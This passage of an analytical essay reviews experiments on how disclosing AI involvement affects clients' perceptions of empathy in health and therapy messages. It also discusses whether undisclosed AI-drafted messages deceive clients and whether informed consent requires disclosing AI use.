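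The researchers conclude that the evidence for a bias against AI is limited. That seems a little too strong, because they used a 1% significance level, and the drops for understanding and caring would both have been significant at the usual 5%. Their readers were also judging advice to someone else, from texts chosen because they sounded human. The two experiments are consistent with an AI label having a real but modest effect that depends on people noticing it. A small notice at the bottom of a portal message might therefore have very little effect on how clients feel about the support, partly because many wouldn't read it.

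Even without a label, clients can also react to AI if they suspect it was used. Rubin and colleagues asked people how much they thought AI had helped with a reply they believed came from a human. The more help they suspected, the less empathetic and supportive they found the reply. If suspicion caused this, practitioners who say nothing about AI will lose some of its benefit whenever clients begin to suspect it.

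But the researchers didn't decide who would be suspicious, so the cause could run the other way. A person who finds a reply flat may conclude that AI helped write it, much as clients on the Indian helpline grew suspicious of human counsellors who seemed inattentive. The link between suspicion and lower ratings is also less secure than the main label effect. Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated the first study at Stanford with 272 people and a newer model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The label effect was 0.47 standard deviations, somewhat larger than the original. Suspicion was again associated with lower ratings, but not significantly, and the sample was much smaller than Rubin's.

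### When a human and AI write together

The label "AI wrote this" is inaccurate for a draft that a nurse has read, corrected and chosen to send. In an experiment closer to level 3, researchers would tell participants that a human and AI had both contributed.

Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, did this early on. They showed 2,280 people the same medical advice under one of three labels: human physician, AI, or human and AI together. In the first of two experiments, people found the advice more empathetic under the human label than under the AI label (by 0.27 standard deviations) or the joint label (0.26). They made no distinction between the joint label and AI alone. The second experiment gave the same pattern, and there people were also less willing to follow the advice if AI was involved. They found it equally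 easy to understand under all three labels. (The joint label was actually the true one throughout, since a physician had edited ChatGPT's drafts.)

This result was discouraging for clinics because it suggested that the public doesn't think better of AI answers when a human has checked them. But the joint label in the second experiment described a chatbot whose answers a doctor revised. A client may think differently of her own doctor using AI as a tool, even if the steps are the same.

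A later Japanese experiment varied how much AI help readers were told about. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026) had 261 people read texts, all produced by GPT-4o, and rate their fictitious authors. The researchers then said that AI had written or edited some percentage of the text, from 0 to 100, highlighted those sentences, and asked for new ratings. This is closer to what happens when a client finds out, because readers had already formed an impression of the author.

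Readers rated the author as less trustworthy, caring, competent and likable as the share of the text credited to AI increased. Of 183 comments that called the use of AI appropriate or merely assistive, 125 were about texts with less than half attributed to AI. Of 103 comments that complained about the author's lack of effort, 77 came from readers who were told that AI had contributed half or more.

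Readers were much less tolerant of AI in personal writing. The drop in perceived caring was largest for a group of texts that included a thank-you letter and a letter to a friend in hospital. After learning that AI had contributed 30% of the hospital letter, one participant wrote, "I just wanted some words of encouragement in their own voice." A condolence message from a nurse is closer to that letter than to the medical advice in most of the other experiments. However, participants rated each author twice, before and after learning about the AI, so they could easily have guessed that the researchers expected their ratings to change.

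Practitioners can also face this penalty before they have written anything. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care* (2026), 1,030 people read advertisements for fictitious family doctors. Doctors who said they used AI seemed less warm and less competent than doctors who said they never used it, and participants were less willing to book appointments with them. However, few real doctors advertise that they never use AI, and some of the gap may reflect a preference for doctors who make that promise rather than a penalty for using AI.

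### Choosing a human and preferring the AI reply

Participants in most label experiments can't choose whether a human or an AI replies to them. When Rubin and colleagues let people choose between an immediate AI reply and a slower human one, many waited for the human. They expected a person to understand them better, share their feelings, care more and make them less lonely. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, some waited just so that a human would read what they had written, even though they would get no reply, so better wording can't explain their choice.

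*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) examined both whether people chose human or AI empathy and how they rated the replies. In the first three studies, participants imagined themselves in a situation such as a father's death, chose a card from a deck marked "HUMAN" or "AI", and rated the reply on a seven-point scale. The labels were always true. In the fourth study, participants wrote about six events in their own lives and chose whether a human or AI should respond to each. They later received up to two replies, one from each source they had chosen.

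| Study | People | Writers of the human replies | Chose the human | AI lead in empathy | AI lead in feeling heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 | Student research assistants | 57.1% | 0.89 (one combined score) | |
| 2 | 196 | Student research assistants | 57.8% | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 195 | Crisis responders and selected online participants | 62.1% | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 148 | Online participants | 58.4% | 0.26 | 0.26 |

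In every study, people chose the human more often but rated the AI replies higher. In the first two, knowing the source accounted for a little over a fifth of the variation in each person's ratings. That share fell to about 15% in the third study, where the human writers were better, and about 5% in the fourth. The preference for humans was also fairly mild. In the fourth study, 48% of participants chose a human for most of their events, 26% chose AI for most, and the rest split their choices evenly.

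The fourth study is the most realistic, but participants who received both kinds of reply were comparing replies to different events, and had chosen whether a human or an AI would respond to each. If they gave their more painful troubles to a human, the human writers had a harder job.

People may want a human for reasons that the rating questions didn't capture, so the result may not be the paradox the researchers call it. Answers to the supplementary questions are limited evidence of this, because AI replies did not reliably score higher than good human replies on how authentic they felt or how connected people felt to the writer.

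The Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* presents one possible reason for wanting a human, which is that human empathy takes time, attention and emotional energy, so receiving it shows that someone thought you were worth the effort. Wenger and colleagues found partial support for this. Replies that seemed to have taken more effort made people feel more heard, and in two of the studies the link was clearly stronger for human replies. But participants thought the AI replies had taken more effort than the human ones, even though they knew AI had written them. The researchers suggest that some people may have answered as if the AI were a person.

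If so, a client who reads effort into an undisclosed AI draft, as Clarke did with her therapist's long email, will probably feel more heard. The experiments can't confirm this directly, because Wenger and colleagues never falsely labeled a reply.

### From single messages to real care

All of this evidence comes from short exchanges, usually one message and one reply between strangers, whereas a therapy client may read a hundred messages from the same person. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* compared 3,265 AI replies from six models with 1,290 human ones and found that a single template fitted between 83% and 90% of the AI replies in the main sample, while the human replies were more varied. One templated reply can be lovely, but they may seem mechanical after many of them, as Koko's co-founder found. This doesn't seem to happen right away, since participants in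 Wenger's first study picked an average of eight or nine AI replies in one sitting and still rated them higher.

A long relationship could weaken or strengthen the label effect, though none of these experiments tested this. A client who knows from experience that her nurse cares might not mind an AI-drafted sentence, or she might mind more because she had relied on the nurse's messages as a sign of that care.

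The participants were mostly online volunteers, and few needed help at the time. The AI texts came from models far weaker than those of late 2026. Ruben and Cavalier used GPT-3.5, Rubin mainly GPT-4, and Wenger GPT-4o. Better models have probably widened AI text's lead over human text. They would not necessarily reduce the label effect, which is measured by comparing identical texts, and Zhao found no reduction with a newer model.

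The researchers also measured people's ratings, not whether a label changed their symptoms. Howcroft and colleagues cite evidence that empathetic care reduces pain and distress, so a client who finds a message less empathetic might do slightly worse, but that evidence is about empathy from practitioners. The closest measure to health was willingness to follow medical advice, which did fall in the second experiment by Reis and colleagues. In the same experiment, though, people were about as likely to save a link to the service when they thought it was run by AI (18.5%) as when they thought it was run by a physician (19.3%), so how people rate AI may not be a good guide to what they do.

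It is unclear whether the effect will shrink as people get used to AI. Festor and colleagues suggest that familiarity may explain their weak results, and in the Japanese experiment readers who knew more about AI were more tolerant of it. Zhao's result from late 2025 is evidence against the effect shrinking, as is the experiment with doctors' advertisements, where younger participants, who have presumably used AI more, reacted more strongly against it.

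Familiarity with AI could also change how people read unlabeled messages. The Duke respondents in 2023 apparently assumed a clinician had written them. If clients come to expect AI in every message, they may no longer give a nurse full credit for condolences she wrote herself.

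## Is it deceptive to send AI-written words under a human name?

A client who assumes that her nurse wrote a message is mistaken if AI drafted it, but her mistake doesn't prove that anyone deceived her. In their Hastings Center briefing, Athmeya Jayaram and Kellie Owens argue that sending AI drafts under a clinician's name "could be a form of deception" because clients expect messages from their care team to represent human judgment. Whether it is deception depends on what deception requires and on what the client takes the clinician's name to mean.

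### Lying, misleading and deceiving

A nurse can send an AI draft without lying. On the most widely accepted definition, which James Edwin Mahon sets out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a person lies if she makes a statement to someone else that she believes is false, intending him to believe it. Keeping quiet is normally not a statement, so on this definition there are no lies of omission. A true statement meant to mislead, which philosophers call a palter, isn't a lie either. In one of Mahon's examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks, which is true, but she had a date with him last night.

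A person can deceive without saying anything, as a man does when he wears a wedding ring to make his colleagues think he is married. Deception has to succeed, whereas a lie is still a lie if nobody believes it. The philosopher Thomas Carson's definition covers most cases: one person deceives another if she intentionally causes him to believe something false, or to go on believing it, when she knows or believes that it is false.

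Philosophers disagree about whether a person can deceive by doing nothing. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan think so. An example is a parent who doesn't correct a child's belief in Santa Claus. Joseph Ellin, whose account appears in *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying*, counts deliberately withholding information as deception if it leads the other person to a false conclusion. Mahon distinguishes ignorance from error. Someone who has no idea what the capital of Estonia is doesn't have a false belief about it, unlike someone who thinks it is Riga. Similarly, a client who has never wondered who types up her doctor's notes is only ignorant, but a client who believes her nurse wrote a condolence message that was written by AI is in error.

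They also disagree about whether deception must be intentional. Carson, Jennifer Saul and many others hold that it must, and that someone who causes a false belief by accident has only misled. Sharkey and Sharkey (2021), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, argue that this view focuses too much on the deceiver and too little on the deceived. Care homes sometimes give baby dolls to people with dementia, and some residents come to believe that the doll is a real baby, try to feed it and give up their own bed for it. The toymakers didn't intend this. The Sharkeys also cite moths whose camouflage fools predators, though that example is a poor guide to what a nurse owes her clients. On their view, someone who believes that a robot cares about her has been deceived, whether or not anybody intended it.

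Some of this dispute is about words. Even if we should call the unintended cases "misleading", the client still has the same false belief. Intention matters more for blame, but people are also to blame for some results they should have foreseen. The Sharkeys apply this point to the people who build and sell robots, and it applies equally to a hospital that knows its clients assume a person wrote their messages.

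It can be hard to say whether a sender intends the false belief. A nurse who sends an AI-drafted condolence presumably intends to comfort the client. If she would be just as content for the client to know about the AI, the client's false belief is a side effect. But suppose a clinic leaves out the notice because an AI label makes clients slightly less satisfied, as Cavalier and colleagues found at Duke. The clinic is then relying on clients' false belief to keep them more satisfied, which would count as deception even under Carson's stricter definition.

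According to The New York Times' *That message from your doctor?* (2024), officials at several health systems acknowledged that they don't disclose AI-generated content in portal replies. They may have had innocent reasons, such as thinking that the clinician's review made a notice unnecessary. A nurse who uses the tool may have had no say in this, so if clients are deceived, the people who chose the default settings may be more responsible than she is.

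### What the nurse's signature means

A person who signs a message might be claiming to have written it, to agree with it or to take responsibility for it. All three are usually true when people write their own letters, but machines can separate them. Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour (2026), in *Generative AI & Two Forms of Decoupling*, give two examples involving an autopen, a machine that reproduces a person's signature. In 2011, President Obama authorised the use of an autopen to sign legislation while he was abroad. The White House relied on a legal opinion that a president may delegate the physical signing but not the decision to sign. In 2022, fans who had paid $599 for a "hand-signed" copy of a book by Bob Dylan discovered that the signatures were identical. The publisher offered refunds, and Dylan apologised for "an error in judgment".

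The machine signed for both Obama and Dylan. Obama's signature showed that he had approved the bill, and he had, but Dylan's fans were paying for something he had personally touched.

Most messages from a clinic resemble the bill. A client who receives advice about her cholesterol needs to know that her doctor approved it and will answer for it, and she may well assume that someone on the staff prepared the text. The physicians interviewed in California saw their signatures this way. A condolence message is closer to Dylan's book, since it matters to the client largely because of who it comes from and what that person did. A helpline that promises "real people", as Koko did, also comes closer to advertising its messages as hand-signed.

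The nurse can take responsibility for a draft. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that to assert something is to make oneself answerable for it. Machines can't be answerable, they say, so a machine's output gives people a reason to believe something only if a human accepts responsibility for it. A practitioner who reads and signs a draft does this. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026), which concerns academic writing, sets a stricter standard: the signer must not only approve the text but also be able to understand, justify and defend its claims. A nurse can meet that standard for "call us if the rash spreads". She can also meet it for "I was so sorry to read this", perhaps more easily, because nobody is better placed to know whether it is true.

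That sentence claims that the nurse read the client's message and that it made her sorry. If both claims are true, the sentence is true, whoever wrote it. (Whether words she didn't write can express her own sorrow is a question about authenticity.) But a model can easily add a claim it has no basis for, such as "I have been thinking of you all morning". If the nurse notices that this is false and sends it anyway, she is lying.

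If the nurse skims the draft and misses the sentence, she doesn't believe it to be false, so she hasn't lied. She may still have deceived the client on another of Carson's definitions, which covers people who have no view about whether a claim is true. In one example, Michael has no idea whether a bridge is safe but convinces Gertrude that it is. If the bridge is dangerous, he has deceived her. The comparison isn't exact, because Michael sets out to convince Gertrude, whereas the nurse doesn't know the sentence is there, although she does know she hasn't checked.

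Even if every sentence in the message is true, the client may still wrongly believe that the nurse wrote it. The nurse and the clinic helped cause that belief by putting the nurse's name under the message. They only left in place the client's general assumption that nurses write their own messages, but the client had no belief about this particular message before it arrived. She came to believe that the nurse had chosen these words for her because she read them above the nurse's name.

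This makes the condolence misleading about authorship if the client draws the inference. It isn't enough to make the nurse a deceiver on the stricter definitions, since she might sign every message out of habit without thinking about what the client infers. Practitioners may not even think they are hiding anything. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) summarises earlier research by Draxler and colleagues, which found that people feel little ownership of AI-generated text but still declare themselves its authors.

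### The argument from convention

Perhaps clients shouldn't assume that the person who signs a message wrote it. Someone who gets a greeting card from her aunt doesn't think her aunt wrote the verse. Voters know that presidents have speechwriters, and customers know that a bank's letter of apology is a template. These practices don't deceive people because they are widely known. On this argument, a nurse who signs an AI draft is doing what people have long done with words written by others.

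The argument has good philosophical support. A servant who tells an unwelcome visitor that "Madam is not at home" isn't necessarily lying, even if Madam is upstairs, because the phrase can be a polite way to say that she doesn't want visitors. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the servant has to believe that the visitor understands it that way, and he is lying if he expects the visitor to take it literally.

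Ludwig's *Proxy Assertion* sets a similar condition for speaking through someone else. When Kevin Lewis, a spokesman for Barack Obama, denied in 2017 that Obama had ever ordered surveillance of a US citizen, the denial committed Obama as though he had made it himself. According to Ludwig, a spokesperson's words commit the principal only if the principal has authorised the spokesperson, and the audience knows this and is "in on the general arrangement" by which one person speaks for another. He compares a spokesperson who may choose her own wording to a ghostwriter. His account shows why readers' knowledge matters so much to the argument from convention, but it concerns spokespeople, who speak openly on someone's behalf, so it doesn't show that every hidden ghostwriter deceives.

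Readers don't need to know who wrote each message to avoid being deceived. *Wordsmiths and the Business of Rhetoric*, a study of speechwriters, retells a story about Ted Sorensen, who wrote for John F. Kennedy. When someone asked whether he had written the line "ask not what your country can do for you", Sorensen answered, "Ask not." The audience laughed. They knew that presidents use speechwriters, so his refusal to say who wrote one line didn't mislead them. By the same reasoning, a clinic could avoid deception without labeling every message, as long as its clients knew that AI drafts many of them.

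The greeting card is a weaker precedent because anyone can see that the verse is printed, while a portal message looks the same whether or not the nurse typed it. A better comparison is a card whose verse is printed in a convincing imitation of the aunt's handwriting. Most people who received one would feel that she owed them an explanation.

Convention can excuse silence about AI only if the practice is common knowledge, meaning that clients know about it, practitioners know that they know, and so on. This has to be true of the clients who receive the messages, including those who have never used a chatbot, and of the kind of message in question, so it isn't enough that most people have heard of ChatGPT. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) reports an experiment on how people judge the senders of written messages. When nobody mentioned AI, readers formed nearly the same impressions of the senders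 as readers who knew that the senders had written everything themselves. Readers who were certain that the sender had used AI were much more critical. Since people do mind AI use, the readers who were told nothing about it apparently didn't think to suspect it.

The same seems to have been true in health care, at least among the Duke respondents, who apparently took unlabeled replies to be human. Awareness has probably grown since, but a clinic relying on this defence needs some reason to think its own clients know that unlabeled replies may be written by AI.

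Clients may come to expect AI in some messages sooner than in others. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* summarises research which found that users of AI writing tools consider them acceptable for formal messages but inauthentic for personal ones. If clients come to think the same way, they will expect AI in refill notices and test results long before they expect it in condolences. Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour accept that expectations about writing can change, and they borrow a comparison from mountaineering, where a person who uses ropes has still climbed the mountain but a person who arrives by helicopter has not. People may one day regard a condolence that a nurse worked on with AI as her own, but one she sent without reading would still not be hers.

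Clinics that don't disclose their use of AI also slow the spread of the convention that would excuse their silence, because their clients have to learn about the practice from the news or from a therapist who accidentally leaves her instructions to the AI in a message. A clinic could establish the convention much faster by describing its practice openly.

AI-written messages can upset people even when they know that AI was involved. After the shooting at Michigan State University, Vanderbilt University's Peabody College sent its students a condolence email with a note that ChatGPT had helped to write it. The students were upset, and Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour suggest that the students had expected personal attention. If everyone knew that AI helped to write messages sent under a human name, the practice wouldn't be deceptive, but clients who want personal attention still wouldn't get it.

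### From session notes to AI replying alone

The risk of deception generally rises with the level of mediation, because the client has more reason to form a false belief and that belief is about something more important to her. The table covers cases where nobody has told the client about the AI and she doesn't expect it.

| Level | What the client may wrongly believe | Is silence deceptive? |
|---|---|---|
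| 1. Paperwork | The practitioner wrote the notes herself | Rarely, since most clients probably have no view |
| 2. Decision support | The practitioner worked without AI | Usually not, if the final judgment is hers |
| 3. Signed drafts | The practitioner chose the words | Seldom for a refill notice, often for a condolence |
| 4. Live suggestions | The replies are the practitioner's own response to her | Usually |
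| 5. AI replying alone | A person read her message and answered it | Yes |

The level alone doesn't determine whether a client is deceived. A doctor at level 2 who says "I think it's gallstones" is telling the truth if she has considered the AI's suggestion and agrees with it. If she only reads the answer off her screen, the client is wrong to believe it is the doctor's judgment, even though she chose every word. A nurse at level 3 who rewrites most of a draft may leave her client with hardly any false beliefs.

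Live suggestions are more troubling than signed drafts because a client whose therapist responds within seconds to what she has just said naturally infers that he is listening and thinking. Few clients would expect him to be reading from a screen. Declan's therapist went further by presenting ChatGPT's ideas in the session as his own. Still, a counsellor who glances at a suggestion and then says what she was going to say anyway deceives the client very little.

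At level 5, the signature is false in almost every sense. The person named didn't write the message, approve it or even read what the client wrote. If the message begins "I was so sorry to read this", no person read it or felt sorry. A defender might cite Ludwig, who notes that a spokesperson can speak for a principal who is asleep or even dead, to argue that a counsellor can speak through software while she sleeps. That argument might work if the client knew about the arrangement, but at level 5 the client thinks the counsellor is awake and typing.

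A person can lie through a machine, even if Sparrow and Flenady are right that machines can't assert anything and so can't lie. A customer can do this by entering false answers at a cash machine. Likewise, the people who put a human name on the software's replies are responsible for what clients conclude. In *Empathy-Simulating Chatbots*, Fernandes describes two ways chatbots can deceive. Some users don't know they are talking to software, while others know but still believe it understands and feels for them. An open chatbot can avoid the first problem by making clear what it is, but Level 5 depends on clients not knowing.

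### When a client asks "Are you an AI?"

When a client asks directly whether AI wrote a message, the practitioner can't claim that everyone knows about the practice, because the client doesn't take the answer for granted. She also can't say that she never thought about what the client believed. If she answers falsely, she causes the client to keep a belief that the client was ready to give up. Chisholm and Feehan count this as deception by action rather than omission, and hardly any philosopher would disagree.

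At level 5, "No, I'm a person" is false, and whoever designed the service to give that answer is lying to the client. At levels 3 and 4, "I'm a real person" is true but may mislead. A client who asks whether she is talking to an AI in the middle of a painful conversation probably wants to know whether a person is reading her messages and deciding what to say. A counsellor who has been choosing sentences from a list of AI suggestions and replies only that she is a real person is doing what Mary did when John asked about Valentino. To be honest, she would have to add that software suggests some of her wording. She could also say, if it is true, that she reads every message and decides what to send.

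The counsellor might not answer. Silence can count as a statement when the setting gives it a fixed meaning. In *People v. Meza*, a 1987 California case, a prospective juror stayed silent and didn't raise his hand when questioned. The court took this as a negative answer, which made him guilty of perjury. A text chat has no such rule. On the Indian helpline, about half the clients whose doubts went unaddressed became frustrated, persisted or left, so they can't all have taken silence as a no. Avoiding the question is therefore less clearly deceptive than answering it falsely. But if the counsellor changes the subject hoping the client will assume that a human is writing unaided, and the client does, that is deception by Ellin's definition.

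### Deceiving clients for their own good

A practitioner could admit that her silence about AI deceives clients and still defend it as kind. Medicine has a long tradition of deceiving patients for their own good. Sharkey and Sharkey cite examples the philosopher Sissela Bok gave of deceptions meant to help or protect people, including placebos, white lies and the lies doctors used to tell the sick and dying. They add that this last practice is now uncommon.

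Therapeutic privilege is the idea that a doctor may withhold information if hearing it would seriously harm the client. It is meant for facts that the doctor can't undo, such as a tumour. A clinic might argue that it also covers AI-written messages, because a widow shouldn't have to read a notice about software under a message about her husband's death. That has some force, since the notice could well hurt her. But the clinic itself created the fact it wants to hide, and it could have avoided the problem by having a nurse write three sentences of her own. It could also have told the widow about AI drafts when she first signed up for the portal.

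Lies to people with dementia are easier to defend. Cox, Cheong and Ooi (2023), in *The use of deception in dementia-care robots*, explain that carers often try to keep people in the early stages in touch with reality, for instance by reminding them of the date and the names of their relatives. In later stages this can cause distress, and carers may tell what the researchers call therapeutic lies. For example, a woman asks where her dead parent is, and the carer says, "they'll come tomorrow". The truth might make her grieve as if for the first time, and she may not remember it long enough to come to terms with it.

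Most clients who receive AI drafts can understand and remember that AI was involved, so this reason for lying to them doesn't apply. Cox and colleagues also define a therapeutic lie as one that benefits the person receiving care rather than the carer. They acknowledge that carers sometimes lie to save time on explanations or because a home is short of staff, and find deception caused by a lack of resources harder to defend. Clinics adopt drafting tools partly to relieve overworked staff. Clients may also benefit from faster or warmer replies, but those benefits come from using AI, and the clinic needs a separate reason for hiding it.

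Placebos show why the two must be kept apart. A doctor who gives a deceptive placebo lets the client believe that a dummy pill contains a drug. With an open-label placebo, she tells the client that the pill has no active ingredient but may help anyway. Some trials have found that open-label placebos also relieve symptoms, and where they work as well as deceptive ones, the doctor has no medical reason to lie.

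An AI draft sent with a notice that AI wrote it is like an open-label placebo, which patients know is a placebo. In the experiment by Ruben and colleagues, ChatGPT's replies had a lead in empathy over physicians' replies, and about two-thirds of that lead remained when the replies were labeled honestly. A clinic that hid the AI would be deceiving its clients to gain the remaining third.

Those replies, however, answered medical questions. In a condolence, the belief that the nurse wrote the words herself may provide most of the comfort, and a notice that AI wrote them might destroy that comfort. The defence of benevolent deception is strongest here because the benefit depends on concealment, but this is also where the client would be most wrong about something that matters to her.

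Whether the benefit can justify the deception depends on what makes deception wrong. Sorell and Draper, whom the Sharkeys criticise, think that deception in robotics is wrong only when the deceiver manipulates someone for his own ends. By that standard the kind nurse has done nothing wrong, though a clinic that hides AI to protect its satisfaction scores might have. The Sharkeys judge deception by its likely harm, whatever the deceiver's motives. They worry, for example, that families will spend less time with an older relative because a robot seems to be meeting her needs. Similarly, clinic managers who see a steady flow of warm messages may find less reason to give nurses time with clients.

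Another objection doesn't depend on harm. *The Fundamental Fallacy of “Empathic AI”* argues that clients are entitled to expect mutual recognition in a clinical encounter, roughly meaning that each person acknowledges the other as a person. Honesty and respect for autonomy both depend on it. A practitioner who keeps a client believing something false because the client is happier that way has stopped treating her as someone who can judge her own relationships. The practitioner has also put the client's trust at risk. For example, a client relies on her nurse to tell her that a scan is clear, because she can't check it herself. If she learns that the nurse lets her believe comforting falsehoods, she has some reason to doubt what the nurse said about the scan.

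This reply defeats the benevolent defence when the client can understand the truth, cares who chose the words and could easily have been told. Most bereaved people who write to a clinic probably meet all three conditions. The reply is less convincing at level 3 than at level 5, because a nurse who has read the client's news and decided how to answer it has already given the client a good deal of recognition. It is weak for a refill notice whose author the client doesn't care about, or for a person with advanced dementia who can't use the information. And it fails if the client has said that she knows the clinic uses AI and would rather not hear which messages it drafted, because she has then chosen not to be told.

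## Does consent to care require knowing that AI is involved?

A practitioner can owe her client information even when her silence doesn't deceive the client. If a surgeon never mentions that an operation occasionally causes paralysis, the patient can complain that she agreed to it without knowing something she needed to know, even if the possibility had never crossed her mind. A client who wasn't told that AI was involved in her care could make the same complaint.

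Informed consent means agreeing to care with an adequate understanding of what it involves. Gerke and Simon (2025), in *How Should We Think About Ambient Listening and Transcription Technologies’ Influences*, distinguish the ethical practice of informed consent from the legal one. The ethical practice rests on respect for autonomy, the idea that people should make the decisions about their own bodies. The legal duty is narrower and usually requires a physician to disclose the material risks of a treatment and of its alternatives.

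American courts began to recognise the legal duty to obtain informed consent in the early 1960s. According to *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Cohen, 2020), a client who sues must show that her physician failed to disclose a particular risk, that the harm then happened, and that she or a prudent person in her position would have decided differently if she had known. Even then, the physician is not liable if an exception applied, such as an emergency. A client who discovers that her therapist took his replies from ChatGPT usually cannot show such a harm. She may still have a good ethical complaint, and the courts' tests of which information is important enough to disclose help in judging it.

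### Who decides what is material?

US states are divided about evenly between two tests for what a physician must disclose. The practitioner-based test comes from *Natanson v. Kline* (1960), a Kansas case, and requires a physician to disclose whatever a reasonable practitioner would disclose in similar circumstances. The client-based test comes from *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), which concerned a young man whose surgeon hadn't told him that back surgery could paralyse him. The court held that a risk is material if a reasonable person in the client's position would be likely to consider it significant when deciding whether to go ahead.

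The practitioner-based test works badly for new technology. Cohen points out that there is no settled practice yet, and that whatever practitioners do first may become the standard. If hospitals routinely leave the notice off AI-drafted messages, a reasonable practitioner would too, and the omission would pass the test only because it is common.

The client-based test avoids that circularity, but it depends heavily on the word "reasonable". Surveys show that most clients want to be told about AI in their care, but not which clients would refuse care if told, or whether refusing would be reasonable.

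Under British law since *Montgomery v Lanarkshire* (2015), doctors must also disclose a risk if they know, or should know, that the particular patient would find it significant, as Pruski (2024) explains in *AI-Enhanced Healthcare*. Hope had sought therapy for her trouble trusting people, so her therapist had more reason than most to expect that an AI-written condolence would matter to her. But *Montgomery* is about risks, and Pruski doubts that a patient's dislike of AI makes a treatment riskier.

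Ethicists often define material information more broadly. *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* (Spector-Bagdady and London, 2025) quotes a definition from Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp, who describe it as the information that allows a client to act with substantial autonomy on her own values, desires and beliefs. This can include things that matter to a client but don't endanger her.

### Hatherley's case against a duty to disclose

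The philosopher Joshua Hatherley (2024) argues in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning* that practitioners have no general duty to tell clients about AI. He asks only whether it is wrong not to tell them, and leaves open whether telling them would be wise or even best. His argument covers only decision support (level 2 on the scale of mediation), such as software that predicts an intensive care patient's chance of dying within 30 days. He rejects four arguments for disclosure.

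**Risk.** Medical AI can fail in ways that might harm a client. Attackers can tamper with the input data, a system that works in one hospital may perform badly in another, and many systems are less accurate for some ethnic groups. Hatherley thinks people exaggerate the danger of attacks, whose most likely purpose is insurance fraud. He says hospitals should fix, restrict or stop using unreliable or biased systems rather than ask clients to accept the risk. He also sees a double standard, since doctors have biases that harm clients and nobody expects doctors to disclose them.

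This is convincing when the hospital can fix the fault, but less convincing when a flawed system is still better than the alternative. Cohen imagines breast cancer software whose training data included too few African-American women. Its advice to them might be worse than its advice to white women but still better than what they would get without it. Their doctor would then have good reason both to use the software and to tell them about its weakness.

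The ethicists Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argue that clients have a right to refuse AI in diagnosis and treatment planning. A weak version of this right covers only decisions that AI makes alone, while a strong version covers any AI involvement. The strong version would require disclosure, because clients can't refuse something they don't know about.

In the argument Hatherley examines, the strong right rests on a right to act on rational concerns about the future. A client might worry that a few companies will monopolise diagnosis, or that AI systems will come to control important institutions, even if she doesn't think AI will get her own diagnosis wrong. Her concern counts as rational if she can explain consistently how this might happen, and her explanation fits the scientific evidence and the reasonable judgment of informed people.

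Hatherley replies that the same reasoning would give clients a right to refuse managed care, since people have had rational concerns about it for decades. Clients have no such right. A right to refuse AI would also become very expensive as manufacturers build AI into X-ray and MRI machines, because hospitals would have to maintain a second set of equipment for clients who objected.

But the expense depends on what the client is refusing. An MRI scanner without AI may be very expensive, while a nurse can write a message without AI in a few minutes. A right to know about AI also may not depend on a right to refuse it. In slides for a talk, Holm (2024) lists knowing that AI was involved, and how, among the minimum rights of clients, and lists a right to "human only" care separately. A client who knows that her clinic uses AI can decide how much to confide in it, or look for another clinic, even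 if she can't get human-only care there.

Ploug has since offered a simpler reason for such rights. The Royal Society of Medicine's *AI in healthcare needs patient centred regulation to avoid discrimination* quotes him as saying that patients "have different values" about accuracy, bias and the role AI plays in their care. This reason suits therapy much better than a theory about the future of society, because a client who wants a human listener has a preference about her own treatment and can defend it without predicting how society will change.

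*Keeping the Patient at the Center of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Findley, Woods and colleagues, 2020) argues, as Hatherley presents it, that information is likely to be material to consent if disclosing it would lead a substantial number of clients to change their decisions about care. AI use probably meets this test, because the subject attracts both hype and fear, and because of algorithmic aversion, people's tendency to prefer human judgment even to an algorithm that performs better.

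This argument is appealing partly because researchers can test it. They can describe the same recommended treatment to two groups, mention AI to only one, and count how many people in each accept. Cohen suggests a very similar experiment and guesses that AI's involvement will matter a lot to people when it largely makes an important decision.

Hatherley borrows one of his four replies from Cohen, who points out that a doctor's judgment draws on many things, including vague memories of a lecture, what colleagues did during her training, recent journal articles, and how her last 30 patients fared. No one thinks she must list these for a client, who would find it odd if she did. If AI is just one more influence on her judgment, it's hard to see why she should mention it in particular.

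Another reply is that relying on clients' preferences can give appalling results. In a homophobic society, many clients might refuse treatment if they learned that their doctor was gay. Findley's test would then require gay doctors to disclose their sexuality, which is plainly wrong, so the test can't be right as it stands. Hatherley adds that there was no evidence that people who were averse to algorithms were also averse to doctors who used them. He also regards algorithmic aversion as irrational, so he doubts that it would sway a reasonable client.

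In the experiment with doctors' advertisements, people were less willing to book with doctors who use AI, which has since weakened the claim about such doctors. Cohen's list of influences also applies only while AI remains one influence among many. He thinks a duty to disclose becomes more plausible when AI plays an outsized part in the decision. He imagines a client who goes to a renowned diagnostician but unknowingly gets a junior colleague's diagnosis. She would have a grievance even if the junior colleague was competent.

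The example of the gay doctor shows that numbers alone can't settle what is material, but not that every preference about practitioners is like homophobia. A doctor's sexuality doesn't affect how he treats patients, and forcing him to reveal it would expose him to discrimination. But whether AI helped produce a diagnosis or a letter is a fact about the care itself. Ethicists also accept some preferences unrelated to skill. Spector-Bagdady and London, for example, count a wish for a practitioner of one's own gender as a valid interest. Findley's test therefore needs to exclude preferences based on prejudice or irrelevant facts. A large change in clients' decisions would then still be good evidence, though not proof, that information is material.

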